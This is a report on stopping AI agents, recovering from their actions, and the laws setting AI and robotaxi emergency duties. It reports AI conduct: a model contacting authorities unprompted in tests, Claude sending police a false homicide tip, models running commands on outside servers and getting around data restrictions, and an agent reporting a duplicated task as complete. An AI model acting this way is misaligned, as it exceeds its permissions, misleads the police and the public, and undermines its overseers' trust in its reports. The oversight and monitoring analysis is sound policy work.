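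Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made. If the shop's last checkpoint dates from just after refund 30, restoring it erases the agent's record of the next ten refunds, and the agent pays them again, at a cost of $300. To prevent this, the system has to keep a separate record of which outside actions have already happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws this point from several recovery systems published this year.

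Making each payment safe to repeat also helps. The agent gives every refund a unique reference, such as "kettle-040", which engineers call an idempotency key. If the bank receives the same key twice, it pays only once. This is useful even when nobody has ordered a stop. If the bank pays but its confirmation gets lost, the payment looks to the agent as if it failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that trying again then duplicates the payment.

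### How well agents recover

Researchers have built recovery systems much faster than they have measured them. *Always-On Agents* (June 2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that researchers almost never measured how well rollback worked. It also found no shared test for comparing the leading approaches. STRATUS's developers did report that it solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two sets of tests, but that figure reflects the whole system, not just its ability to undo.

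*UndoBench* followed in October and measures recovery directly. Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the fault was that the outside service carried out the agent's request but the agent received an error. Across 2,880 pairs, the agents completed 84 per cent of the normal runs. In the pairs where they did so, they recovered from the fault only 47 per cent of the time.

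Retrying after an error, the usual response, caused duplicate effects in 53 per cent of trials. On five tasks where the outside service had no protection against duplicates, retrying caused them in all 400 trials. Where the service recognized idempotency keys, using them raised recovery from 40 to 100 per cent for a subscription renewal and from 65 to 100 per cent for a wire transfer.

But only three of the twelve services in the experiment recognized the keys. Over all twelve tasks, the keys raised recovery from about 43 to 53 per cent, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the true gain could be zero. A private log of the agent's own actions barely helped, with recovery at 44 per cent, because it showed that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had carried it out. An agent's deployer alone therefore can't guarantee a clean stop, because much of the protection has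 to come from the bank or website that receives the request.

The main experiment used two small open models, which are far weaker than the best current ones. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between completing tasks and recovering in commercial models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also ran the agents with two different programs, and the recovery rate was about 47 per cent with each.

Even a careful, capable agent can duplicate an action by retrying it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 posted a product announcement to LinkedIn and got no reply in time. It checked the recent posts before trying again. The second attempt succeeded, but then the first post appeared late, so the announcement went up twice. The agent reported the task as complete. In another run, a GPT-5.4-mini agent acted on a misleading error message and sent an email twice.

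### Work that the stop doesn't reach

The late LinkedIn post also shows that stopping an agent may not stop what it has already started. If the deployer had halted the agent after its first attempt, the post could still have appeared, because the agent had already sent the request. Work that an agent has handed to others or scheduled for later can also continue after a stop.

Suppose that, before the order to stop, the shop's agent had passed 20 of the remaining refunds to another company's agent and asked the bank to make 10 more at midnight. The shop's agent stops correctly after 40 refunds, but the other agent still makes its 20 and the bank makes its 10, which brings the total to 70. The shop has paid out $2,100, although everyone involved saw its agent stop at $1,200.

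A deployer can keep a list of everything an agent has handed off and cancel each item, but if the agent starts dozens of helpers, and those start helpers of their own, the list could become long and incomplete. The midnight payments are easier to find because they are all at the bank, but someone has to remember to cancel them.

A safer arrangement would make permission expire unless someone renews it. Factory workers already use a physical version. Universal Robots describes a switch on the handheld control that must be held in its middle position while a worker moves the robot manually. The robot stops if the worker lets go in surprise or clenches in panic. A deployer could give an agent and all its helpers a permission that lasts one minute at a time. If the deployer stopped renewing it, they would all lose access within a minute, including any helper that nobody had listed. This would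 work for another company's agent only if that agent depended on the same permission, for example to draw on the shop's bank account.

However, a fault in the renewal system would also stop every agent that depends on it, perhaps including one that monitors hospital patients. Before each agent starts work, the deployer would have to decide what the agent should do if a renewal doesn't arrive, as a drone pilot does before take-off.

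## Emergency duties already placed on AI systems

AI agents have no full equivalent of California's emergency rules for driverless cars, but lawmakers have given some other AI systems, and the companies behind them, duties in emergencies. The closest match to a first responder interaction plan is the crisis protocol that California requires for companion chatbots, which people talk to for company.

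### A crisis protocol for companion chatbots

California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), prohibits an operator from letting its chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to Californians, usually the deployer.

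The protocol's only specific requirement is that users who express suicidal thoughts get a message referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator decides the rest of the protocol, including how the chatbot recognizes these users. The operator must publish "details" of the protocol on its website, but the statute doesn't specify how much detail.

Operators do not need anyone's approval for their protocols. From July 2027, they must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from these reports. An earlier draft of the law also required regular outside audits with published summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law leaves enforcement largely to the people harmed, who can sue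 for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of whether a protocol works. A low number could mean that a chatbot has few suicidal users or that it misses most of them. A high number doesn't necessarily mean the protocol works either. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Each of those messages could have counted as a referral.

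In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, done before SB 243 took effect, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 chatbot apps by posing as a user with worsening suicidal thoughts. They rated 15 apps marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. A common failing was not giving the right emergency number. SB 243 tries to fix that problem, so repeating the study on apps available in California would be a good test of the law. Operators' reports won't arrive until 2027 and probably won't show whether it works.

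New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from those that don't. This enforcement is closer to how California treats car companies, because a public official can act before anyone has been hurt.

Most AI agents fall outside SB 243, which exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, a business's operations or technical assistance. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasts companion chatbots with general-use models such as ChatGPT. But the statutory definition depends partly on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, so a personal agent that chats with its owner every evening might qualify as a companion chatbot. Even then, the protocol would govern only what the agent tells its owner, and the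 operator wouldn't have to alert emergency personnel or answer their calls.

### When an AI company tells the police about a user

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over messages about gun violence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent threat, which was its threshold for a police referral, and contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

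Canada's federal privacy law allowed OpenAI to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security, but didn't require it to. After Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned its representatives to Ottawa, the company loosened its threshold so that it could refer a user who hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, and acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new policy.

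It is unclear whether a report would have saved anyone. Police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and at one point had removed guns and later returned them. A report in June 2025 might have led to another visit, or officers might only have added it to their existing records.

American law similarly allows companies to hand over customer data without a court order in an emergency, but doesn't require them to. The European Union's Digital Services Act is stricter. Article 18 requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It isn't settled whether a chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

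One privacy argument against compulsory reporting is that filters would flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 20 million users in a country and 20 of them are planning to kill someone. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 18 planners and about 20,000 other people, or roughly 1,100 for every planner. Human reviewers could clear many of the 20,000, but some cases would be hard to judge because a novelist can type the same sentence as a murderer. An armed police visit can end badly, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear one may stop telling a chatbot what they would tell nobody else.

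O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* makes a version of this argument against AI models that report people on their own initiative, warning that false positives would endanger people who were only curious. The subject had become contentious in 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes contacted the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing in tests where it was given tools and told to act boldly. Ben Hyak, co-founder of a company that monitors AI products, called this illegal, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*.

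These objections are strongest against automatic reporting. They are weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where employees had already read the messages and found them alarming enough to ban the account. A reporting duty that began only at that stage would affect far fewer people, though companies might respond by having employees read fewer messages.

These rules cover when a company contacts the authorities about a dangerous user, not how an agent treats emergency personnel. But OpenAI's contact for Canadian police could be useful if one of its agents started jamming a dispatch centre, provided that whoever answers can stop the agent.

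### The stop button in the European AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the closest legal counterpart to an emergency stop. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them and bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The Act doesn't define a safe state. If an agent were stopped partway through sending refunds, for example, its maker would have to have decided whether it should finish the current payment.

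The deployer chooses who oversees the system, so the stop button in Article 14 belongs to the deployer's own staff. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "recipient" for someone who experiences an AI system's action without having any part in producing it. If an agent attacks a hospital's servers, the hospital's network engineer is a recipient, and Article 14 doesn't give recipients a button.

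The staff may also not know when to press the button. Reed and colleagues point out that users may be unaware of failures the model's developer knows about. They argue that regulation built on human foresight and control may become unworkable for agents, and that reviewing problems afterwards no longer manages the risk effectively. This seems right for a fast-moving agent, though having a button that is pressed late is still better than having no button.

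Many agents also fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system's classification depends on its maker's intended use. The listed high-risk uses include sorting emergency calls and dispatching police, firefighters and ambulances. An agent that answers calls for a dispatch centre would therefore need a stop control, but a general-purpose agent that floods the same centre with calls might not.

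The duty hasn't started yet. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to a delay, and the high-risk rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch and on 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The AI Act's Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly its developer, to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, violations of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have their own reporting rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and so does a voluntary EU code of practice:

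| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most powerful models, if they sign | As above, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
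| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to before December 2027. It is in a part of the Act that generally applied from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start later.

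SB 53 comes closest to involving emergency personnel. Developers send ordinary incident reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The emergency office must also accept reports from the public, so a dispatcher could file one about an agent, but the law doesn't require anyone who receives the report to have the agent stopped.

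The statute covers only "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or bodily injuries caused by loss of control over a frontier model, which is a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. If an agent jammed a dispatch centre for an hour but everyone who needed an ambulance survived unhurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. The incident also wouldn't be a loss of control if a user had told the agent to jam the centre.

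New York's 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore has more time after an incident to report it than one that monitors them well, because it finds the incident later. None of these laws regulates what the agent does to emergency personnel in the meantime.

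### Automated calls to emergency lines

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is the oldest law in this area and the one that most directly limits what an agent may do to an emergency service. It bans using an automatic dialling system or an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to call American emergency lines, including 911 and the emergency lines of hospitals, poison control centres, fire departments and police. The ban does not apply to calls made for emergency purposes or calls the recipient has agreed to.

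The Act was written for telemarketing machines, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Supreme Court had decided in 2021 that a dialling system is "automatic" only if it uses a random or sequential number generator, so an agent that looks up a hospital's number and rings it isn't an automatic dialling system. Because of the FCC's ruling, the ban still applies if the agent speaks in a synthetic voice.

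In 2025 the Supreme Court weakened the ruling somewhat by deciding that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A court would probably still agree with the FCC, since an AI-generated voice seems clearly artificial.

The exception for emergencies is sensible, because an agent whose owner has collapsed ought to call 911. It is less clear whether the exception covers an agent that hears a scream in a film and calls an ambulance. The FCC defines emergency calls as those made necessary by a situation affecting people's health and safety, and this call wasn't necessary, although the agent had a reason to make it.

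The Act's main remedy is damages. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The threat of damages may deter a deployer, but a dispatcher whose lines are full of calls from one agent needs the calls to stop, and the Act doesn't provide anyone to contact. It also doesn't specify whether the user or the deployer "makes" a call that an agent decided to place.

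In 2012 Congress told the FCC to create a do-not-call register for dispatch centres. The FCC wrote the rules that year, but in 2021 the register still wasn't operating because of concerns that a leaked copy would give attackers a list of lines to jam.

The ban on artificial voices doesn't cover an agent that communicates silently, for example by filling in a form on a police website.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

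Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a tip submitted to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com at 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026. The Philadelphia Police Department uses the website to collect information about open homicide cases. The sender claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street where the killing took place, but the website hadn't given a description of the killer. The sender also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

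Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, wrote the tip. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting a form. Anthropic concluded that Claude was probably just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, and if true, training a model not to deceive people might not have prevented the tip.

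The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to homicide detectives. Officials didn't explain why the website marked it as spam. A tip with a believable name and telephone number might have reached the detectives.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October, perhaps because they met that day. The police searched the website's records and found the tip only after Anthropic told them about it. They called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, though the full delay was 81 days, or nearly three months.

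Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the tip alongside other incidents in which Claude did things on real websites that it shouldn't have. In one, a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In others, models ran commands on outside servers or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

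Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, it built new tools that blocked every case in the report in its tests. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organization, welcomed the disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification.

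A single company is rarely the developer, deployer and user of an AI agent. Anthropic was all three in this case, so no information could get lost between separate companies, but it still took more than ten weeks to notice that its model had written to the police.

### Which duty applied, and what a car-style plan would have changed

Probably none of the duties above applied to the Philadelphia tip. SB 243 didn't apply because Claude wasn't acting as anyone's companion. Even if Haiku 4.5 is large enough to count as a frontier model, SB 53 didn't require a report because nobody was hurt. The RAISE Act hadn't taken effect yet. The EU's rules didn't apply to a website in Philadelphia, and the limits on robocalls don't cover web forms.

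Pennsylvania has a criminal law that describes almost exactly what Claude did. It is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. But the offence requires a person with that knowledge, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip before September.

On 29 September, the day after Anthropic found the tip, AI company leaders including its chief executive met President Trump at the White House. They signed an agreement to police themselves, which the president called "morally binding", according to ABC News. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported on 10 October that the White House now requires disclosure. A city police department would not learn from disclosure to Washington alone that it should check its tip records.

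Much of a driverless-car company's plan would have been useless here because the police had no reason to suspect that an agent was involved. They wouldn't have used instructions for halting Claude or a telephone line answered within 30 seconds, and they wouldn't have sent a keep-out order.

A reporting deadline would have helped a little. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip, which would have met a 15-day limit but missed a 72-hour one. The other 72 days of the 81-day delay passed before the company knew about the tip. The California DMV's requirement to monitor cars continuously addresses that earlier period. A similar rule for agents would require deployers to check what their agents submit to outsiders, starting with anything sent to police or emergency services.

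A rule like the operational design domain, which sets out where a car may drive, might have prevented the tip. Anthropic's instructions listed only what Claude mustn't do. A list of the kinds of page where Claude could submit forms would almost certainly have left out police tip lines. Random browsing makes such a list harder to write, but Anthropic could have had Claude fill in the forms without sending them.

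If prevention had failed, the police could have used an identifier on the submission to learn that an AI agent had written it and which company to call. They might have reached Anthropic the next morning, provided someone was checking the spam folder.

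## Reporting, penalties and permit restrictions

Someone has to find out when a company neglects its emergency duties and be able to act on it. For driverless cars, California's tools range from requiring a company to report on itself to taking away its permit.

### Reporting a stuck car

Until 2026 the California DMV learned about stuck robotaxis only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. Companies still testing had to file "disengagement" reports, which counted the times the driving system switched off or a safety driver took over. Once a company had a permit for commercial service, it no longer had to give the DMV these reports or crash data. The largest fleets therefore had the lightest reporting duties, although they were the most likely to get in an ambulance's way.

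The California DMV has now abolished disengagement reports, reasoning that they revealed little about safety because they mixed routine takeovers with real failures. Companies must instead report immobilizations, whether they are testing or carrying paying passengers. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a person drives it, on the scene or remotely. For each one, the company must record:

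- the speed limit on the road
- how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it
- what people tried before that
- whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or first responder
- whether it interfered with the scene of an active emergency
- whether it stopped on rail tracks
- whether several of the company's cars got stuck at the same time

Companies must also report how many miles their cars drive. With both figures, the DMV could calculate how many times per million miles stuck robotaxis obstruct emergency crews. Neither San Francisco's 2023 tally nor NHTSA's 2026 letter includes that rate. The California DMV's deployment rules also require a company applying to start commercial service to summarize its immobilizations over the previous 12 months.

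However, the definition leaves out most of what went wrong in San Francisco's blackout. Of the 1,593 long stops, only the roughly 63 in which people had to retrieve the car would have counted as immobilizations. A car that waits twenty minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives off doesn't count, even if it blocks an ambulance during that time.

Some of the answers in these reports also depend on what the company noticed. Waymo and the city still disagree about how many cars emergency workers moved during the blackout. The DMV would need the fire department's records to check such reports.

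### A ticket without a fine

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket.

Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. That date is in the statute and in a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California State Assembly's hearing paper gives 1 January, which appears to be a mistake. The officer records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself, and leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer saw driving that clearly put people in danger and marked the notice as a priority.

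The company is responsible for forwarding police notices about itself to the DMV. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how an officer could check that a notice arrived. Emailing the DMV a copy would fix this and take the police almost no effort.

The notice also has no set penalty. A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine, and California can suspend the licence of one who collects four points in a year. That limit wouldn't make sense for a fleet. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, or about 22 million a year, which is about as far as 1,900 motorists driving 12,000 miles each. Four violations a year would be an excellent record for 1,900 motorists. The DMV would need a limit per mile, and the rules don't set one.

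For now, the notice is mainly a way to start an investigation. The DMV can ask for the car's video and its data on speed, braking and steering. It can also send the company a Preliminary Information Notice, a formal demand for information about traffic violations or risky behaviour. If the company doesn't reply, the DMV has grounds to act against its permit.

### Why the DMV seldom suspended anyone

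Since April 2026 the California DMV has been able to restrict a company's service without stopping it. It can reduce the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, and it can require a safety driver or support staff in the car under some conditions. The department says it can also limit the cars' speed and the weather in which they drive. The company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

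A permit restriction can address the failure that led to it. For example, if a company's staff can't keep up with calls from dispatchers, shrinking its fleet would reduce the number of calls.

Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and the California State Assembly found that it had acted against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. A Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021 after small rounding errors shut down its driving system, and the federal recall that followed covered three cars. Cruise lost its driverless permits only after the pedestrian crash, although its cars had been blocking emergency crews for months.

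Suspending a permit takes a company's whole fleet off the road because of problems with some of its cars. The DMV would have to explain to many passengers why they had lost the service after one car blocked a fire engine. The company would also have strong reasons to contest the decision.

Companies can also calculate the expected cost of a penalty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspension would cost a company $50 million, but only one in 100,000 blocked fire engines would lead to a suspension. The expected cost of blocking a fire engine is then $500. A $10,000 fine imposed one time in ten has an expected cost of $1,000, so it deters twice as much even though the penalty is 5,000 times smaller.

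Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. Companies know that a regulator that can only revoke licences can rarely justify doing so.

The DMV can still suspend or revoke a company's permit if its cars pose an "unreasonable risk" or an imminent hazard. Covington points out that the regulations don't define an unreasonable risk. The DMV's new list of enforcement tools still doesn't include fines. A robotaxi company needs a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers, so either agency can end the service.

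### What SB 1246 requires from July 2028

In August 2025 a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it (Office of Sen. Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). Companies have no duty to provide assistance at the scene, as Conklin (2026) explains on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

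From 1 July 2028, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires a company to immediately dispatch a local technician when it learns that one of its cars has crashed or got stuck and is causing an obstruction or hazard, or when an emergency official or 911 centre asks for one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car or tow it away. Traffic and parking enforcement staff count as emergency officials for this purpose, which makes sense because they are often the first to find a stuck car.

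If a failure in a shared system immobilizes a substantial number of a company's cars, the company must immediately tell the local authorities and dispatchers where the affected cars are and what state they are in. The San Francisco blackout might not qualify, because the failure must arise from shared software, communications, navigation or "a shared operational system", and the blackout began with a fire at an electrical substation. A city could argue that the cars stalled because they all depended on the same overloaded remote assistants. That seems the better reading, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by mentioning power cuts.

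The law also addresses the 53-minute hold. A company must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call, and enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it plans for. It must also acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes. The new fines don't cover these duties, so the DMV would have to enforce them through the permit.

Every quarter, companies must send the DMV records of their technicians' response times and of how they handled immobilizations, obstructions and officials' requests. The DMV will publish summary statistics for each company. This reporting could be the most useful part of the law, because outsiders currently know so little. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026) could not establish how many technicians Waymo has, how quickly they arrive, or whether they are its own employees. The state's police training commission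 will also have to certify the companies' training and written guidance on manual overrides. That gives someone outside the company a reason to check whether the instructions work.

### What the fines would cost

A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or report a fleetwide failure. It can impose up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs or interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The city or county has to sue, and it keeps any penalties.

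The 30 minutes run from the request for a technician, so any time an official first spends trying to move the car alone doesn't count. The Redwood City car probably wouldn't have led to this fine. The Waymo that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during the blackout would have led to one only if someone had asked for a technician within the first ten minutes. Deputy constable Banda's three and a half minutes in Dallas would have been far too short.

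If all of the roughly 63 cars that people retrieved after the blackout had blocked emergency crews long enough to incur a penalty, a court could have imposed at most $630,000, or $10,000 per car. It could have reduced that amount because the power cut was outside Waymo's control. Keeping one extra technician on duty around the clock takes about five employees and might cost $500,000 a year. Avoided fines alone would cover that cost only if the technician prevented at least 50 maximum penalties a year.

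A city attorney may not think a single $10,000 penalty is worth a lawsuit. A suit over dozens of cars after a blackout is more plausible. For everyday obstructions, slow published response times are probably a bigger risk to a company than penalties, because the DMV could use them to justify restricting its fleet.

### How the ten-minute rule disappeared

The first drafts of SB 1246 were much stricter. They fixed how many remote staff a robotaxi company needed and how soon a technician had to arrive:

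| Stage in 2026 | Remote staff per robotaxi | Technician's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | At least 1 to 3 | Within 10 minutes |
| May amendments | At least 1 to 5 | Within 20 minutes, at least 90 per cent of the time |
| Bill before the Assembly, June | At least 1 to 5 | Within a maximum time set by DMV regulation |
| Final law, September | No ratio | DMV guidelines on "reasonable" times |

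The March draft also set a $10,000 penalty for any interference with emergency work, without the 30-minute allowance. A company could have owed that amount for a car like the one in Dallas. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), the draft would have let cities collect $1,000 for a drivable car that obstructed a road for more than five minutes, and three violations would have been grounds for restricting or revoking a company's permit.

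Companies objected that technicians couldn't reach much of California in ten minutes. They claimed that some highway exits are more than 60 miles apart, citing exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40. California numbers its exits by the mile, so those two are about 28 miles apart, which is still too far to drive in ten minutes.

The bill's author then agreed to the 20-minute target, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). This was a reasonable compromise, since a company could have missed the target on one call in ten because of traffic without breaking the law. But the Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) argued that any maximum time would set companies up to fail, because nobody can predict traffic. It recommended the guidelines that ended up in the law and the 30-minute allowance.

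The DMV must adopt the guidelines by 1 July 2028, taking into account factors such as location, traffic and fleet size. It could still write them as a percentage of calls answered within a set time. But the law has no fine for missing the guidelines, so the company pays nothing extra if a technician sets off immediately and arrives after two hours, unless the car is obstructing an emergency.

The staffing ratio had weaker support. To cover its whole fleet, Waymo would have needed 1,000 remote assistants under the March ratio and 600 under the May ratio. It has about 70 on duty. The Assembly Transportation Committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to watch. With only three, they tended to micromanage and mistook normal driving for trouble. This finding has little bearing on Waymo, whose assistants only answer requests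 from the cars and don't watch them.

### Supporters and critics

Firefighters, police chiefs and highway patrol officers supported SB 1246. The firefighters' union told the Senate Judiciary Committee that driverless cars had interfered with San Francisco fire and medical scenes more than 70 times in 2023, and that firefighters can't fight a fire while they're moving a car. This argument is strong even without a rate per mile, because the bill would make the company deal with obstructions however common they are.

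The service workers' union SEIU sponsored the bill. It also wanted the remote jobs to be in the United States because driverless cars replace human drivers, but the final law requires only "remote drivers", who steer or brake a car from a distance, to be in the country. Waymo told the state it has no remote drivers, so its assistants can stay in the Philippines.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (April 2026) that the bill prescribed methods instead of setting performance standards. A staffing ratio, for instance, doesn't account for how often cars need help. The objection is right, since a company whose cars rarely need help can safely employ fewer people.

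The same argument is weaker against the ten-minute rule, because how soon a technician arrives is a measure of performance, even if ten minutes was the wrong number. The Reason Foundation also wanted the state to see how AB 1777 worked before adding to it. The final law addresses much of the objection, because legislators dropped both the ratio and the ten-minute rule, and the July 2028 start date gives AB 1777 two years to operate alone.

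The Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that minor incidents could flood dispatchers with notices, because the bill at that stage would have required a company to alert local officials to any event that might affect "multiple" vehicles. The final text narrows this to a "substantial number" of cars but still doesn't give a figure.

### The federal bill

Congress is considering similar duties nationwide. Representative Mullin's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds at any hour. They would also have to give NHTSA an emergency response guide and a short "rescue sheet" for use at the scene, and the agency would publish both on a searchable website.

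The bill is stricter than California's law in two ways. Cars would have to comply with a keep-out order within two minutes of the official issuing it, and it would not be enough for the company to instruct them within that time. Driverless cars would also have to comply with any emergency order that a human driver would have to obey, a duty that California's statute does not state.

The bill would also extend the existing federal fines for vehicle safety violations to breaches of most of its duties. These fines are currently up to about $28,000 per violation, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

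Waymo, San Francisco's mayor and the city's fire chief support the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waymo's support is understandable, because officials say the company already does much of what the bill requires and new competitors would have to do the same.

The bill went to committee when Mullin introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, Mullin will have to reintroduce it. A rival proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, could undo California's rules. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed in April would override all state and local laws on automated vehicles.

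### Drones: heavy penalties, seldom used

Penalties for flying a drone into an emergency are much harsher than any a robotaxi company faces for a single car. Under federal law, a pilot who knowingly or recklessly interferes with firefighting, police work or another emergency response can owe up to $20,000. Knowingly interfering with a wildfire crew can bring two years in prison. In 2024 Congress raised the general maximum penalty for unsafe or unauthorized drone flights to $75,000 per violation.

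The FAA uses these powers sparingly. In August 2024 it announced proposed penalties totaling $341,413 against 27 drone operators, an average of about $12,600 each, for violations between October 2022 and June 2024. Not all of the violations involved emergencies. Over the same 21 months, the agency received more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, or over 2,000 in total. Many of those reports were probably mistaken or impossible to check, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how often violations are punished. But a pilot who flies where they shouldn't has little reason to expect a fine.

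The authorities caught the drone pilot who hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles. About three weeks after the crash, he signed a plea agreement requiring him to pay for the repairs and do 150 hours of community service. But that crash damaged an aircraft and made international news. Investigators have much less to work with when a drone forces planes to land for twenty minutes and then flies home, even though the fire can spread during that time.

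### Robots: checks before sale and after accidents

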